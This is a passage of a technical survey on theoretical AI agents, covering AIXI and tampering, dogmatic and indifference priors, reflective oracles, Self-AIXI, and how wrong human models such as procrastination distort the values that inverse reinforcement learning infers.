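Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn of its physical nature if someone tampered with it. They eventually found that they were assuming different rules for how AIXI continues after actions it would not have chosen. The formula defines what AIXI does next only if its past actions were its own choices. Behaviour after any other history is "off-policy", and the definition has to be extended to cover it.

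Suppose engineers attach an electrode to the agent's hardware. The agent computes "left", but the electrode makes its arm move right, and its reward falls. The obvious extension of AIXI takes the recorded actions as given. The record shows that the agent moved right and its reward fell, so the agent learns that moving right was a bad idea but learns nothing about the electrode.

Wyeth's version replaces the recorded actions with the ones it would have chosen at each step, which it works out from the history of percepts. The record becomes "chose left, saw the arm move right, reward fell". The best explanation is that something in the environment can alter the agent's actions. If the physics of the electrode explains the alterations, the same physics implies that a falling anvil would alter every later action, so the agent has a reason to avoid the anvil.

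Wyeth proved that when a computable process corrupts this agent's actions, the agent is as likely to receive any given series of percepts as standard AIXI would be in an environment with the corruption built in. It therefore handles tampering as well as AIXI handles any other feature of its environment. The proof does not establish that the agent would learn about anvils in time. For that, engineers would have to tamper with it harmlessly before giving it any power to damage itself.

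The proposal also needs a reply to Christiano, because an agent that studies its own hardware might conclude that physics determines everything it does. Wyeth expects the agent to keep believing in its own control wherever it really has control, because it computes its past choices with certainty but could predict them from physics only roughly. Christiano thought this same gap in the agent's knowledge was too fragile to rely on. Wyeth's argument is stronger for exact AIXI, whose choices no program in its class can reproduce, than for the approximations people could build. He acknowledges that an approximation might mistake its own past errors for tampering and seek more computing power to prevent them.

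### Bad priors

So far the problem has been that no hypothesis in AIXI's class describes the agent correctly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI can also fail badly when the true environment is in its class and has a positive prior probability. The cause is the programming language used for AIXI's hypotheses, which determines how long each program is and therefore how much weight it gets. When the task is only to predict a computable sequence, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

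Leike and Hutter's main example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, they define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They call that outcome hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment keeps some weight, so the class of environments is as broad as before.

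With ε = 0.1, the agent starts 91% sure that deviating leads to hell. While it follows the policy, the hell environment and the usual mixture make identical predictions, so this figure doesn't change. If total reward ranges from 0 to 1, deviating has an expected value of at most 0.09. The agent will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Leike and Hutter describe a sequence-prediction task in which the policy gets only every third digit right. The agent would keep following the policy and earn an average reward of 1/3, although random guessing would earn 1/2.

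This agent predicts the results of its own behaviour well. Hutter had already proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. The proof does not cover actions that the agent never takes, which are exactly the actions it expects to lead to hell.

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior makes an agent with a fixed lifetime believe that nothing it does matters. The prior uses a programming language in which every program has an equally long version for each way of flipping the agent's binary actions. For every program that rewards pressing 1, another with equal weight rewards pressing 0. All actions therefore have the same expected reward throughout the agent's life, however it behaves. Strange models cancel in pairs, as hoped, but the true model cancels as well. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's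 thesis, adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter consider these languages unnatural. In the one behind the indifference prior, every program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps, and the language stops working if the lifetime grows. The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. With ε = 0.1, a prefix of about 4 bits lets the dogmatic language run any ordinary program. Translation in the other direction takes more bits because it has to include a description of the policy. A rule that allowed only languages with short translations from some standard one would limit the bias, but somebody would still have to choose the standard, and researchers have not found a natural one.

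Some settings are safe from bad priors. An agent that cares only about its next reward isn't deterred by a prior that predicts permanently low reward later, and AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction when its horizon is a single step. A sufficiently patient Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if its class contains only Markov decision processes in which no mistake is permanent. AIXI's class is much broader, and in the real world an agent can make permanent mistakes, such as destroying its own hardware.

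An agent with a dogmatic prior could discover the truth by experimenting more, because the truth is in its hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as one remedy, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, which adds an exploration rule and approaches optimal behaviour on average in every computable environment, whatever the language. But BayesExp has to explore even when it knows that doing so is very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the formal standard by falling into a trap, since every action is optimal once nothing can improve. More exploration would not correct the errors that Christiano and Bensinger describe. Christiano's agent already spends its time testing strange hypotheses, and an agent that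 dropped an anvil on itself as a test would be destroyed before it could use the result.

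## Agents whose hypotheses include themselves

AIXI can't learn exactly what it is, because its hypothesis class contains no description of AIXI. Several theorists have tried to fix this by making the agent predict its own actions, changing the class to include the agent, or both.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own class

AIXI considers only environments that are programs, but it is not a program itself. To choose an action, it has to add up the weights of all the programs that fit its record. Some programs run forever without returning the next percept, and no program can determine in general which ones. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe AIXI as harder to compute than any environment in its class.

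A more powerful class doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the environments could use a device that reveals whether any ordinary program halts, the agent would have to predict machines that use the device. The device can't determine in general whether those machines halt. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

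Some small classes avoid this difficulty. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. For the repeated game, Leike and colleagues consider a class with one policy for each step t, which cooperates until step t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. An agent that draws its hypotheses about its opponent from this class will itself follow a policy in the class, whatever its prior. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the agent's best policy is no longer in the class. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the question in 1993, and finding a large class that contains its own best policies became known as the grain of truth problem.

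### Joint AIXI

Standard AIXI treats its actions as inputs and scores each program only on the percepts it returns. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, uses programs that generate the whole history, including the agent's actions. When the agent considers an action, it gives each program a weight proportional to

prior weight × the probability under the program of the record so far followed by that action

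If the programs an agent uses as hypotheses also predict its own actions, each action it considers counts as evidence about which program is true. Suppose the agent starts with equal weights on two programs. Under program A, it presses the left button 90% of the time and gets a reward of 1 whichever button it presses. Under program B, it presses the left button 10% of the time and always gets 0. Considering the left button raises the weight of A to 90%, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. Considering the right button lowers the weight of A to 10%, which gives 0.1. The agent presses left, although neither program makes the reward depend on the button. Standard AIXI would leave both weights at 50% and expect 0.5 from either button.

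Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action it would most like to learn it had taken. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the action would cause.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Standard AIXI gives some fixed weight, say one in a thousand, to a program that copies the action into the reward. That program predicts every reward correctly, so the probability AIXI assigns to the whole series of rewards never falls below one in a thousand. In joint AIXI, the copying program also has to predict the actions, and it loses weight whenever it predicts them badly. Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the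 correct series of rewards falls towards zero.

They also prove that a small change removes this failure. The modified agent rescales the probabilities of the possible next percepts so that they add up to one. For example, if it gives 45% to a reward of 1 and 5% to a reward of 0, with 50% missing, rescaling changes these to 90% and 10%. With this change, the agent's probability for the correct next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions the agent takes. Together, the two theorems imply that in the copying environment, the probability the original agent should give to the right reward goes missing, rather than the agent coming to expect the wrong reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter would interpret this missing probability as an expectation of dying.

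The failure is a worst case in which an adversary chooses the actions. No program could generate the sequences that cause it, and the agent's own policy might never produce one, so nobody knows whether joint AIXI would behave well in ordinary environments. The positive theorem covers only the agent's predictions, not the quality of its choices, and Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, though the question is open.

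### How a reflective oracle works

A more thorough repair makes the agent and its environment equally hard to compute. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and otherwise the second wins. If the players are programs that have each other's code, each could try to predict the other by running it. But the first would then be running the second, which would be running the first, and so on, so neither would finish.

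In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given threshold p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

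This exception avoids a version of the liar paradox. A machine could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. If the oracle always answered no, the machine would always output 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the threshold at which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

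A machine can estimate the probability that another machine outputs 1 by repeatedly querying the oracle about whether that probability is above a given threshold. Suppose the probability is 0.7. The oracle answers yes for 0.5, no for 0.75, yes for 0.625 and yes for 0.6875, so the probability lies between 0.6875 and 0.75. Further queries can narrow the range to any desired precision. The first machine never has to run the second, so two machines can query the oracle about each other without an endless loop. Some machines never output anything, and the oracle divides their missing probability between the possible outputs.

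An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, action 0 has an expected reward of 0.5 and action 1 has an expected reward of 0.8. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(reward of action 1 − reward of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.8 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.65

and asks whether this is above 1/2. The answer is yes, so it takes action 1. If the two rewards were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle could pick at random. In matching pennies, the only consistent answers make both players show heads half the time. If the first player showed heads 60% of the time, the second would always show tails, and the first would then do better by always showing tails as well.

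This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose actions this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Each agent is a machine that consults the oracle, so the others can model it as an ordinary part of their environment.

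### A class that contains its own best policies

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem for a very large class of policies. The class contains every policy that a machine with access to the oracle can compute, including all ordinary computable policies. Such a machine can also compute an agent's mixture over these hypotheses. The agent then uses the oracle to compare expected rewards and find its best action, so its own policy is also in the class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that such an agent has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

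A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good choices, as the dogmatic prior showed, so Leike and colleagues turned to agents that explore by Thompson sampling. They proved that if all the agents do this in an unknown computable environment, they converge to a state in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own policy.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and co-authors including Leike and Taylor acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players who know the game but not each other's strategies. They supply the missing proof for repeated games and extend reflective oracles from machines with two possible outputs to machines with any finite number.

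An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, both agents may defect forever. The proofs also assume that the agents consult the same oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle's answers determine which one the agents expect each other to play, so the oracle provides some of the coordination that real agents would have to achieve themselves.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate one. At stage k, the program has provisional answers to the first k questions and checks their consistency by running each relevant machine for k steps. It then adds another question and makes its answers more precise. The answers approach those of a true reflective oracle, although nobody can tell at any given stage how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is still a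 better result than anyone has shown for AIXI. They consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, because its hypothesis class includes the process that produces its own actions, so it has no reason to treat those actions as an adversary's.

### Learning a self-model instead of planning

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that also predicts its own actions, but does so to reduce the search needed for planning. AIXI repeats its search over all future steps after each new percept, whereas Self-AIXI searches only over its next action. It keeps one Bayesian mixture over environments and another, its self-model, over the policies it might be following. It scores each action by the total reward it expects if it takes that action now and then behaves as its self-model predicts. It takes the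 action with the highest score, and the self-model updates on that choice and so gradually learns the improved behavior.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to its own class of policies. Catt and colleagues gave no substantial class that meets this condition, but reflective oracles can provide one. In small experiments, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

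The second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", concerns how far the agent falls short of optimal behaviour. On average, its shortfall after the worst possible next action must be less than 1/γ times its shortfall after the actions it actually takes, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, 1/γ is about 1.11. They conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion".

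Wyeth gives an example in which the condition can fail. An agent on an island would like to reach another one and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0. If the self-model gives a 40% chance that the agent will swim, jumping in is worth only 0.4, so the agent stays where it is. It would swim if it jumped in, since its rule would pick the better action once it was in the water, but because it never jumps, its self-model never gets evidence of this. AIXI would plan to jump in and then swim.

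*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the second assumption by making the agent take a random action now and then. Kim and Lee prove that this version of Self-AIXI eventually comes within ε of optimal behaviour in the situations it reaches, as long as its classes contain the true environment and its own policy. The agent on the island would eventually jump in by chance, but it could also drown by chance. The theorem allows this because no policy can do better once the agent has drowned. Wyeth instead tried to replace the assumption with a theorem that an agent with enough trust in its own future choices acts almost optimally. He later found a gap in the proof and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

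An agent that always trusted itself would have a different weakness. Wyeth imagines a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Standard AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that they go wrong there and stay out, which is the kind of lesson the anvil problem requires. Wyeth sees a trade-off between this ability and the confidence needed to jump in and swim.

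His own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, plans one step ahead like Self-AIXI but uses a single mixture over actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does. A reflective oracle puts the agent's policy in the hypothesis class. The choice between one joint mixture and two separate ones then makes little difference, because the probabilities they assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

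### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A constant factor matters little after a long record, but it can decide a choice the agent makes only once. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Suppose the agent believes its twin will cooperate with probability c, whatever the agent does. With the payoffs above, the expected payoff is 2c for cooperating and 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of c, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

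Now suppose that, under its self-model, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the twin's, and let q be the probability that they choose alike. Cooperating is worth 2q, because the agent gets 2 if the twin matches it and 0 otherwise. Defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above 3/4. An agent that is certain its twin will match it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The agents in the two calculations have the same payoffs and could know the same facts about the twin's program, but they choose differently because they connect their own actions to the world differently.

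*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds a theory of agents that reason in the second way. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that contains the agent, its environment and any other agents. Universes with similar agents tend to have shorter programs. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies can reuse the description, but a universe with two unrelated agents of that size needs about 1,000 bits more. A prior that favours short programs therefore gives more weight to universes in which the agents resemble each other. The paper proves that such a prior always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. The agents don't have to be identical or have access to each other's code.

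Decision theorists disagree about whether cooperation is rational here. Some favor defecting because the agent's choice doesn't cause its twin's choice, and defecting gives the agent a better outcome whatever the twin does. Others favor cooperating because two exact copies in the same situation will choose alike, so one won't defect while the other cooperates. The argument for cooperating is convincing for exact copies, but an evidential agent can also mistake a weak or accidental correlation for a strong one. In the two-button example, it pressed left because this was good news, although pressing left achieved nothing.

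The main convergence theorem allows for mistakes of this kind. If the agents have a grain of truth, they approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. These beliefs become accurate about what the agents actually do, but they can remain wrong about actions that nobody takes. The paper defines a separate "embedded equilibrium" for agents whose beliefs reflect their true similarities. It relies on reflective oracles to obtain the grain of truth.

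### What unlimited computing power leaves out

All the theoretical agents in this section have unlimited computing power. Wyeth notes that such an agent would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, so the theory can't describe how an agent should decide what is worth thinking about. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation of reflective AIXI, since it is unclear how the agent would reason about making itself more intelligent.

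Faster computers may not bring real agents closer to the ideal. Wyeth warns that the result could depend on whether the agent's computing power grows faster or slower than its environment's. In matching pennies, for example, a program that can run its opponent's code in full is in a very different position from one whose opponent can run its code in full. The convergence theorems also describe only the limit, so they don't give a number of steps after which an agent's self-model would be good enough to rely on.

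Real agents are too small to model their world exactly, so they lack the grain of truth that the strongest of these results require. Catt and colleagues expect Self-AIXI to perform well if some policy in its class is close to the optimal one in KL divergence, but they leave the detailed analysis to future work. Wyeth doubts that the theory of AIXI can deal directly with limited computing power. He finds infra-Bayesian learning more promising for this problem. It avoids putting probabilities on the results of unfinished computations.

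## How a wrong human model distorts inferred values

People have limited computing power, forget things, act on false beliefs, and put off work they mean to do. A learner whose human model leaves out these limits usually explains their effects as preferences. Steinhardt and Evans discuss three things a human model can get wrong: which actions the person could take, what the person knew, and what the person was planning in the long term.

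### Actions the person could not take

If a learner wrongly thinks that someone could have done something, it may conclude that she strongly prefers not to do it. Suppose the drinks machine has run out of tea and the learner doesn't know. As before, it starts with equal odds on the customer preferring coffee or tea, and each coffee she buys multiplies the odds for coffee by e, or about 2.7. After ten mornings the odds are about 22,000 to 1, although she never had a choice between the two drinks.

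The learner may also have to work out what counts as an action. IRL theory usually assumes that the data consist of states paired with actions, which a car can record while an expert parks it. A video of two pilots flying a plane is much harder to use because it shows only part of the situation and jumps forward in time, and a pilot's action may be as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod.

Steinhardt and Evans imagine that someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. If the software that identifies actions labels the blow as an action, the learner will treat it as a choice and conclude that the pilot valued hitting the attacker more than ducking or calling for help. But if the pilot made no choice, this inference has no basis. A learner that relies on a ready-made action classifier adopts the classifier designers' answer to the question of what counts as an action, which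 philosophers and neuroscientists still debate. Watching more videos wouldn't correct a wrong answer, because videos don't show the mental processes that distinguish a reflex from a decision.

Computer logs avoid some of this difficulty because software can record what was on the screen and every click. But they contain little about people who seldom use computers, or about anyone's preferences for physical activities.

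### What the person knew

A woman walks to a cafe and finds it already closed. A learner that assumes people know all the relevant facts can't consider that she thought it was open. Under its human model, she would have gone somewhere else if she had wanted coffee, so the learner concludes that she made the trip because she likes walking. An assistant relying on this conclusion might suggest another walk when she wants coffee.

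In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that allows for people having false beliefs. In one example, a simulated person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, the learner infers that she probably likes noodles a lot. If she didn't think it was open, her route is no evidence about whether she likes noodles. When the researchers asked 40 people to explain the same route, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the learner scored highest. One of them was that the person had wrongly believed the noodle shop was open.

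Allowing for false beliefs makes some behaviour ambiguous. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

Forgetting is harder to include in a human model. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting their passwords and has to reset them. If the model assumes perfect memory, the learner may conclude that the person wanted to reset their passwords, because according to the model they could have logged in without doing so. Adding random noise to the model does not fix this well. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, points out that someone who errs badly in one area need not behave randomly in others.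 A noise level high enough to explain all the resets would wrongly imply that the person is erratic at everything.

### How far ahead the person planned

The online book also shows how a wrong assumption about foresight can distort an inferred value. A person chooses repeatedly between two options. The first always gives her chocolate. The second gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and she thinks the chance of champagne is 30%. The learner knows that champagne is worth 20 to her. It sees her start with chocolate and tries to infer how much she values chocolate.

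If she looks only one choice ahead, chocolate must be worth at least 0.3 × 20 = 6 to her. If she plans over N choices, she has more reason to try the second option, because she could go on choosing champagne once she had found it. Let c be the value of chocolate. Trying the second option first is worth 0.3 × 20N + 0.7 × c(N − 1), while sticking with chocolate is worth cN. Choosing chocolate therefore implies that

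c ≥ 6N / (0.3N + 0.7)

The minimum is 9.2 when N = 2 and 16.2 when N = 10. So if chocolate is worth 7 to a short-sighted person, a learner that assumes she is planning over ten choices will put its value at more than twice that. A learner that also considers that she might be short-sighted can explain the same choice without inflating the value. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* similarly treats the amount of computation a person puts into a decision as a latent variable and infers it together with the person's goals.

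### Hyperbolic discounting and Alice's deadline

People may also plan well ahead and then abandon the plan. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d steps away counts for

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k measures how strongly the person discounts the future. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 today is better than $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so she would rather wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Ordinary discounting, with its fixed factor per step, never produces this reversal.

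A "naive" discounter plans by wrongly assuming that her future self will share her present preferences, while a "sophisticated" one predicts her future choices correctly. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin found that naive people put off tasks with immediate downsides and that sophistication reduces this procrastination.

Steinhardt and Evans's main example is Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work costs her 1, and she later receives a reward R, reduced slightly for each day she waits. She does the work on the last possible day. The online book gives a version of this problem with code, in which each day's delay costs 0.1 and the reward arrives the day after the work. With those settings, a naive discounter with R = 7 and k = 4 would behave as Alice does. On day one she compares

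working today: −1 + 7/5 = 0.40

working tomorrow: −1/5 + 6.9/9 = 0.57

and plans to work tomorrow. The next day the comparison comes out almost the same, so she puts the work off again. On day nine, working is worth −1 + 6.2/5 = 0.24 and missing the deadline is worth 0, so she works. If she were sophisticated, with the same R and k, she would work on day three, because she would realise that otherwise she wouldn't start until day six.

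Suppose a learner assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random noise. Without noise, an optimal person who cares about the task does it on day one, since waiting only reduces the reward, and one who doesn't care never does it. The table gives four simplified hypotheses about Alice. This learner can consider only the first three, because the fourth requires hyperbolic discounting.

| Hypothesis about Alice | Probability of waiting for six days | Probability of waiting for eight days, then working |
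|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care (R = 0.5), little noise | about 1 | about 0 |
| Cares (R = 7), little noise | about 0 | about 0 |
| Cares (R = 7), so noisy that each day is a coin toss | 1/64 | 1/512 |
| Cares (R = 7), naive discounter with k = 4 | about 1 | about 1 |

With equal priors on the first three hypotheses, the learner is 98% sure after six days that Alice doesn't care. When she does the work on day nine, it becomes almost certain that she cares but behaves at random. If the class also includes the fourth hypothesis, the learner is split almost evenly after six days between "doesn't care" and "puts things off". After day nine it is over 99% sure that she cares and puts things off.

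Steinhardt and Evans ran the full inference over ranges of rewards, noise levels and discount rates, and found the same pattern. After six days, the optimal model assigned a very high probability to R being less than the cost of the work. When Alice finished, the model's average estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started, because the model attributed all her behaviour to noise, and random behaviour provides little evidence about rewards. The model that allowed hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the hypothesis that she didn't care.

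In the online book's version, with two days left, the optimal model gave only a 0.5% probability that Alice would do the task at the last minute. The richer model gave about 20%, and no higher because it also included optimal people who don't care about the task and discounters too lazy to work even on the last day. Once Alice had done the work, the richer model's estimate of R rose a lot, while its estimate of the noise barely changed.

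Evans and colleagues compared a similar model with human judgement. A simulated person ate at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three. On the other trip, she went to the vegetarian cafe by a long route that avoided the temptation of doughnuts. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts, but the model that included it gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the cafe. This is weak support because the margin of error was 7 points, which makes the result compatible with an even split.

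### What the richer model still cannot tell

Alice's record doesn't determine exactly how much she values the task. A naive discounter with R = 4 and k = 2 would also wait for eight days and work on the ninth. The learner can infer only that she values the task at several times the cost of the work, and even that depends on the example fixing the cost at 1 every day.

Suppose instead that each day has a one-in-five chance of being easy, when the work carries no penalty. An Alice who doesn't discount would now wait on every hard day, since the chance of avoiding the penalty of 1 tomorrow is worth 0.2 and waiting a day loses only 0.1. About one time in six, the first eight days would all be hard and she would work on the last day. Her record would look like procrastination, although waiting was the best policy.

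*Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) proves that data on when a person finishes a task can never rule out that the person is perfectly consistent over time, unless the analyst assumes a particular form for the distribution of costs and benefits. This holds even if the analyst knows the exact probability that the person finishes on each day, as if from unlimited data. The paper uses a simpler form of hyperbolic discounting, which adds to ordinary discounting a single extra penalty on everything after the present moment.

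The assumed distribution of payoffs can greatly affect the estimate of present bias. In one example, the person had no present bias, which corresponds to a factor of 1. Analysts who knew the mean and variance of the payoffs but assumed the wrong distribution estimated the factor at between 0.56 and 0.82. Some of these wrong models fitted so closely that realistic data would be unlikely to show that they were wrong.

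If the analyst also knew what the person would pay each day to have someone else finish the task at once, 20 days of answers could identify the bias in that example, provided the analyst already knew that the person had no ordinary discounting. Five days would be almost useless. Heidhues and Strack conclude that measuring present bias without assumptions about the distribution takes a substantial amount of additional data. So adding hyperbolic discounting to the hypothesis class keeps the learner from becoming falsely certain that Alice doesn't care, but the learner still depends on other assumptions about her costs.

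### One hundred days of boring work

Alice's learner saw her finish the task, but Steinhardt and Evans note that learners often have only short snapshots of many different people, which makes individual plans hard to reconstruct. They compare this to opinion polls that question different voters each time. A 2-point rise in a candidate's support could mean that 2% of voters switched to her, or that 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Some online services follow the same person for years, but they miss what happens offline. For example, they may record a student reading course notes every evening but have no record of the exam.

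Even a complete record of someone's behaviour can favour the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that correctly represents her goal and how the work leads to it predicts all 100. But a model that has the right goal, gets some details wrong and mispredicts two days scores worse than the enjoyment model.

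The same thing can happen when a Bayesian learner compares probabilities instead of counting errors. Say the enjoyment model gives a 99% chance of boring work every day, which leaves 1% for what she actually does on day 100. The goal model gives 99% to her action on day 100 but slightly underestimates her diligence on the other days, with a 93% chance of work on each. Starting from even odds, the learner favours the enjoyment model by about 5 to 1. After records of ten people with similar projects, the odds are about 8 million to 1.

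The goal model would be preferred only if it gave each working day a probability of at least 94.5%, or 98.5% for a goal that takes 1,000 days. Predictive accuracy is therefore a weak guide to values over long horizons, because nearly all of the data test how well a model describes the work and very little tests whether it gives the right reason for the work. The mistake becomes obvious when conditions change. For example, if a shortcut to the goal appears, the enjoyment model predicts that she will ignore it and carry on with the boring task.

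Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. In this example, the learner would give much more weight to day 100, which would fix the problem. But in general, someone would need some idea of a person's goals to tell which predictions matter.

### Would finer-grained data expose the wrong model?

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real data show much more than whether somebody worked. A person studying for an exam may concentrate on the topics it will cover, whereas a person who enjoys studying has no reason to. A model that attributes the right goal to the person should predict these details better.

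The effect can be large. Suppose the student chooses each day between a topic on the syllabus and one off it, and picks the syllabus topic nine days out of ten. If the goal model assigns that choice a probability of 90% and the enjoyment model assigns it 50%, the log odds shift toward the goal model by an average of 0.37 per day. About five days of such data would cancel odds of 5 to 1 against the goal model. This answers the 100-day example well when the data record such details and the goal model predicts them accurately.

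Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable but reply that similar expectations have failed before in language modelling, where a program predicts the next word of a text. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, with phrases nested inside other phrases. An n-gram model doesn't use this structure and predicts each word from the few words before it. In "the letters that she left on the table were", a model that uses the previous three words has only "on the table" to predict the verb from, and those words don't show that it should be plural. Researchers expected models with tree structure to do better than n-gram models, but the tree models predicted text worse, or at least never came into wide use. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that this was because tree structure affects predictions only in uncommon cases. They think it plausible that, for the same reason, correct accounts of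 people's plans will do no better than incorrect ones in IRL.

Large language models have since weakened this reply. They predict text far better than n-gram models and can use words from much earlier in a passage to do so. Simple short-range models were ahead only until researchers had much more data and more flexible models. A sufficiently large model of human behaviour might likewise learn to predict both the months of study and the exam.

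But linguists had not proposed the models that overtook n-grams. These models had no built-in parse trees and were trained only to predict text. A model of human behaviour that succeeded in the same way might predict what people do without containing any part that its designers could identify as a reward function. Language is also an unusually favourable case, because every word of a text tests the model's predictions, whereas people reach long-term goals rarely and often without anyone recording it. Large language models are therefore good evidence that simple predictors can be overtaken, but much weaker evidence that the models that overtake them will reveal what people value.

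### Bob's cigarettes

Steinhardt and Evans also argue that a learner could predict someone perfectly and still get his values wrong. In their example, Bob is a long-term smoker who would continue to smoke even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the health effects, or think he would start again whatever happened. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including many that never arise, so it also does well by Steinhardt's counterfactual standard. But the hypothesis seems wrong, because an assistant that respected Bob's values would presumably not offer him cigarettes at random moments.

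People who doubt that Bob values smoking rely on what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans think this knowledge is hard to express as formal assumptions in a model. One possible link they mention between prediction and values is that people's decisions tend to reflect their values better when they have thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried out the options. A learner could try to predict what Bob would choose after such reflection, but Steinhardt and Evans think that turning this idea into a practical and safe algorithm is a difficult unsolved problem. The learner would also need a human model that could distinguish Bob's reflective choices from his other choices.

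## How large the error in inferred values can become

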